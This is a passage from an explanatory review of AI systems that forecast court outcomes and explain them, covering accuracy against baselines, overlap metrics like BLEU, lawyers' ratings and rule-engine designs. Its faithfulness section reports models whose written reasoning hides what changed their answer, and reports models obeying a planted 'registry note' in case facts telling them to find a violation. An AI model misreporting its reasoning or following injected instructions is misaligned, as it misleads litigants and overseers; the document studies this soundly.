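|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47% | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Unmodified, with statutes supplied for each prediction | 33% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
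| Trained on cases | 65% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Trained on cases and statutes | 79% | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Trained on both, with statutes also supplied for each prediction | 73% | 0.58 | 0.26 |

The best accuracy is only four or five points higher than a program would achieve by always predicting the more common result. Courts in the collection granted 76.7% of applications for regular bail and 72.9% of those for anticipatory bail, which protects someone who fears arrest, so such a program would be right about 74.5% of the time. The paper describes two test sets, one of 15,043 cases and one of 100 that legal experts annotated, but doesn't make clear which of them produced the accuracy figures. If it was the set of 100, a lead this small could easily be due to chance.

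The best version had a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.74, which have a harmonic mean of 0.64, but its reported F1 was 0.55. The reported F1 is therefore probably an average over the separate outcomes, which would mean the model also does badly on some of them. Those are likely to be the rarer ones, such as refusals, which matter most to a prisoner who wants to know what could go wrong.

*TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) describes a stricter test on appeals to India's Supreme Court and High Courts, in which the model receives only the passages that law students had marked as facts. FactLegalLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, predicts whether the court will accept the appeal and then explains why.

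FactLegalLlama predicted the outcome correctly in about 54% of 2,389 test cases. Courts had rejected 52% of these appeals, so always predicting a rejection would have been almost as accurate. XLNet, an older neural classifier that produces no explanations, scored 61%. FactLegalLlama writes an explanation for every prediction, including the nearly half that are wrong, and an appellant reading one gets no warning that the prediction is barely more reliable than a guess.

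### Scoring reasons by word overlap

Both studies scored the reasons mainly by comparing them with a reference text, such as the reasons that an expert or the court had given. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, measures how many of the model's word sequences also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the model's single words that match the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that match, and so on. BP penalizes a text shorter than the reference. METEOR matches single words, gives more weight to covering the reference, and deducts a little when the matching words are scattered. It can also count synonyms as matches.

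Suppose the reference explanation for the deposit dispute is "The landlord may not keep the deposit because he has no proof of the carpet's original condition." The table shows the scores of two possible explanations under the original version of METEOR, with exact matches only.

| Explanation | Legally | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord may keep the deposit because he has proof of the carpet's original condition. | Wrong | 0.65 | 0.89 |
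| Without an inventory, nobody can show that the stain is new, so the tenant wins. | Right | 0 | 0.06 |

The first explanation matches the reference except that it drops "not" and "no". All 15 of its words occur in the reference, as do 12 of its 14 two-word sequences, 9 of 13 three-word sequences and 6 of 12 four-word sequences. The penalty for being two words short is 0.88. The second explanation gives the correct reason but shares only the word "the" with the reference.

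Real explanations are longer, so a single "not" affects the score even less. BERTScore, which both studies also used, compares numerical representations of words and gives more credit for a paraphrase, but it can also give a high score to an explanation that is missing a "not".

These faults make the improvement in the bail system's reasons hard to interpret. Training raised BLEU from 0.02 to 0.22 and then to 0.29. The reasons may have become legally better, or Phi-4 may only have learned the stock phrases of Indian bail orders. The use of BLEU here is a good example of a problem Santosh and colleagues complain about, that research on legal language pays too much attention to convenient but uninformative scores.

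### What lawyers made of the reasons

In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) asked three practising advocates to rate 100 explanations of Indian appeal decisions, 25 from each of four language models. The advocates scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on clarity, usefulness, and how well it linked the facts to the predicted outcome. The table shows their average ratings beside the overlap scores on the larger of the study's two collections.

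| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Qwen had the highest overlap scores, including BLEU, but was one of the two models the advocates liked least. They gave it the lowest rating for linking and rated it well below GPT-4o mini on every criterion.

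High ratings also need careful interpretation, because a rating for "linking" depends on whether the explanation supports the predicted outcome, and a fluent model can write a decent case for either outcome. In *PROSLEX* (2026), legal experts rated from 0 to 4 how well explanations matched the statutes that models had predicted, and even the lowest-rated model averaged 3.16.

Examiners who assessed the legal reasoning were much harsher. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how language models did on the written judgment in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examining committee of experienced members and judges found the facts correct 72% of the time on average and the legal reasoning correct less than 40% of the time, and described one answer as "a collection of mismatched fragments".

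A newer model does better but still falls short of a court. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

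Three senior law students compared the model's reasons with the Court's own and rated how comprehensive each step was, from 1 to 5. The model received no guidance on how to reason in one version and a legal expert's description of the four steps in another.

| | No guidance | Expert's four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3.95 | 4.45 |
| Correct predictions | 18 of 22 | 17 of 22 |

The expert's structure improved the reasons but not the predictions. The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always predicting a violation would also have been right 17 times. GPT-5.4 did hardly any better, even with the Court's own summary of the facts and a list of the precedents the Court went on to cite.

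The students gave almost the same average rating to the reasons for correct predictions (4.27) and for wrong ones (4.20). The sample is small and nearly all the ratings are high, so a modest relationship between ratings and accuracy could have gone unnoticed. But a lawyer can't assume that a prediction is reliable just because the reasons given for it are good.

Lawyers' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use other language models as raters, as Srivastava and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini. The evidence that these ratings match people's is mixed. In *AppellateGen* (2026), an automatic judge's scores for appeal judgments correlated at 0.45 to 0.77 with those of four legal experts. In the study by Raina and colleagues, three models' ratings of comprehensiveness correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average rating, although the models agreed with each other more than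 the students did.

### Do the reasons describe what decided the answer?

None of these ratings measures faithfulness, and FactLegalLlama's design gives reason to doubt it. Each word a language model writes can depend only on what comes before it. FactLegalLlama's instructions put the outcome before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the outcome. The two may still agree, since the same network produces both, but the design doesn't ensure it.

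Newer "reasoning" models write out their steps before they answer, so the steps can affect the answer. To test whether those steps are complete, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful explanation would include the hint's influence.

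*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models changed its answer because of a hint. A language model acting as a strict judge decided whether the written reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases and otherwise left out what had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

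The figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For hints that relied on someone's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% under a lenient method and 53.9% under the strict judge. Much of the gap came from cases where the model mentioned the hint but didn't write that it had relied on it. Young also cites an earlier study that reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8% for the same model, but the earlier study used different prompts.

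The questions in Young's study came from general knowledge and science tests, but a litigant can easily include a hint by accident. If a tenant writes "my cousin, who is a solicitor, thinks I'll win", the model may give a more favourable forecast because of that remark but discuss only the inventory in its explanation.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave seven open-weight models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8, on private and family life. They then asked about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment, with the facts unchanged. The six models with complete results for this pair of articles changed their verdict in 31% to 59% of cases.

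Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming a legal authority is a poor indicator that the verdict depends on it. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they acknowledge, the right answer can be the same for both articles. The state had violated Article 8 in half of their 30 cases. If it had violated Article 3 in none of them, a perfect program would change its verdict in 15, or 50%.

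Another of their tests used American decisions that cite a precedent, and models chose which of five summaries described what the precedent decided. When the researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice in at most 21.7% of cases. A good lawyer might also work out the answer from the surrounding text. Still, if a model cites a precedent as its reason but gives the same answer when the name is replaced, the stated reason doesn't show the reader what the answer depends on.

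Two further results matter more to a litigant. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered the verdict in 14% to 23% of cases, depending on the model. And when the researchers added a false "registry note" to the facts with an instruction to find a violation, five models did so in 73% to 96% of cases. The models would have found a violation in some of those cases anyway. But the parties write much of the text such a program processes, and an opponent could hide a similar instruction in a long document.

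Sadhu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Jambula changed the facts of American injury cases and checked whether a model's account of the decisive factors changed too. The account changed for moderately familiar factors but not for the most familiar ones. A model may therefore give the standard reason even when the facts no longer support it.

Someone could run a similar test on the bail system by changing "no past criminal records" to "some" on a form and comparing the change in the model's confidence score with the statements about the record in the written reasons. In the training data, applicants without a criminal record got bail in 74.6% of cases and those with one in 50.8%. Srivastava and colleagues calculate the confidence score from the probabilities the model assigns to its two possible answers, but they do not report such a test.

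### Judges may not be candid either

A defender of these systems can reply, as Zeleznikow did for Split Up, that judges too may find their reasons after deciding. Lawyers still treat the written opinion as something they can check against the statute and the record. Raina and colleagues likewise compare GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning to the Court's undisclosed deliberations and assess only the published text. They had little choice, because OpenAI showed them almost none of the internal reasoning, though it charged them for about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (word fragments) of it per case, depending on the version.

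The reply is right about one use of these systems, which is finding arguments. When GPT-5.4 cited a numbered paragraph of the facts, that paragraph always existed, so a lawyer could look it up. If a model writes that the landlord has no inventory and therefore can't prove the carpet's condition, the tenant's lawyer can confirm both points and use the argument in court, wherever it came from.

But the tenant also has to decide whether to accept €900. If the argument and the forecast are unconnected, checking the argument does not verify the forecast, and the tenant would not know whether the 81% reflects the missing inventory, the cousin's opinion or the wording of the question.

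The need for a legal ground also limits what a judge can decide, but the model has no similar limit. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 wrote that a point "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". An unlawful interference is a violation, so the analysis could have ended with that finding, but the model went on to the later steps without deciding whether the interference was lawful.

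### Arguing from factors

Language models can also take over the work of HYPO and CATO. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested this with CATO's factors. Each test gave the model a new case and a precedent with four factors each, so the model did not have to find the factors in a text. There were three tasks:

1. List every factor that could be used to distinguish the precedent.
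2. Decide whether one side could emphasise a given distinction and whether the other could downplay it, using CATO's hierarchy.
3. List every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent can't downplay.

An ordinary program worked out the correct answers from formal rules. The five reasoning models, which included GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all scored 100% on the first task, between 65% and 92% on the second, and between 11% and 34% on the third. A version of Qwen3 that answered without writing out its reasoning scored 30% on the second task and zero on the third.

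Scoring on the third task is strict, because one missing or extra item makes the whole answer wrong, but the errors would still matter in court. One model classified identical products as a significant distinction on the grounds that nothing else in the precedent seemed to support the same issue. In fact, the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which also supported that issue. The model's explanation is confidently worded and orderly, and a lawyer would have to trace the hierarchy by hand to find the gap.

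On the second task, GPT-5's reasoning was longer when its answer was wrong (4,456 tokens on average) than when it was right (3,081), probably because the harder problems took more reasoning.

These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score much higher. But a small conventional program answers all of these questions correctly with very little computation, because the task consists of applying fixed rules to a list of factors. There is little reason to use a language model for that part of the work, however good it becomes.

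### Leaving the decision to a rule engine

The obvious design is to have the language model fill in a fixed legal form and have a separate rule-based or case-based system work out the result from it. SMILE+IBP used this design 20 years ago, with a much weaker text-reading program in place of the language model.

In a simpler version, the model fills in the form and then predicts the outcome itself. Nair and Anish built their system, Vichara, this way. It breaks an appeal document into "decision points", each recording an issue, who decided it, the result and the reasons. It then summarises what the appeal court decided and compares this with what the appellant wanted.

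On 56 Supreme Court cases, Vichara was right 80.4% of the time with decision points and 71.7% without them, a difference of about five cases. Its input includes the appeal court's own rulings on individual issues, so this is evidence that structure helps a model read a judgment, not that it helps a model forecast one. In the Strasbourg cases, where GPT-5.4 had only the facts, an expert's structure did not improve accuracy.

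A form also doesn't make the explanation faithful if the model can ignore the form. Sadhu and colleagues cite a study by Somov and others that altered the intermediate structure a model had produced and asked for the answer again. Across 12 models and four sets of tests, the predictions often stayed the same. If the form records an inventory and the model still predicts as if there were none, the form doesn't explain the prediction. RLJP, the program that drafts rules for Chinese criminal charges, has the same weakness, because a language model applies its rules.

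A separate engine removes this problem because it works only from the form. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern one, though it checks whether police may share data under EU law rather than predicting court decisions. The user fills in a form, and the engine applies rules taken from the legislation. If the rules give a clear answer, the engine returns it with the articles that support it.

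If no rule settles the matter, the engine returns "undecided" and prompts for the missing fact most likely to lead to an answer. If two rules conflict, it sends the conflict to an expert, who can correct the rules. The bail system, by contrast, has only two possible answers and gives one even when an important field on the form is empty.

A language model could fill in Bouche-Pillon and colleagues' form, although they do not use one. For the deposit dispute, it would enter "no inventory" and quote the supporting sentence from the tenant's letter. If the model misread the letter, the tenant could correct the entry and the engine would recalculate the result. The model would still have to make a legal judgment about whether a wine stain is ordinary wear, and any reasons it wrote for that entry could be as unfaithful as a free-form explanation.

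It is still unclear how much this design reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly when neural models found the facts for the invented welfare benefit and when Llama 3 coded the American drug-trafficking stops. But neither study had a language model forecast the same cases in free form. A developer would need that comparison, made on documents from before the decision.
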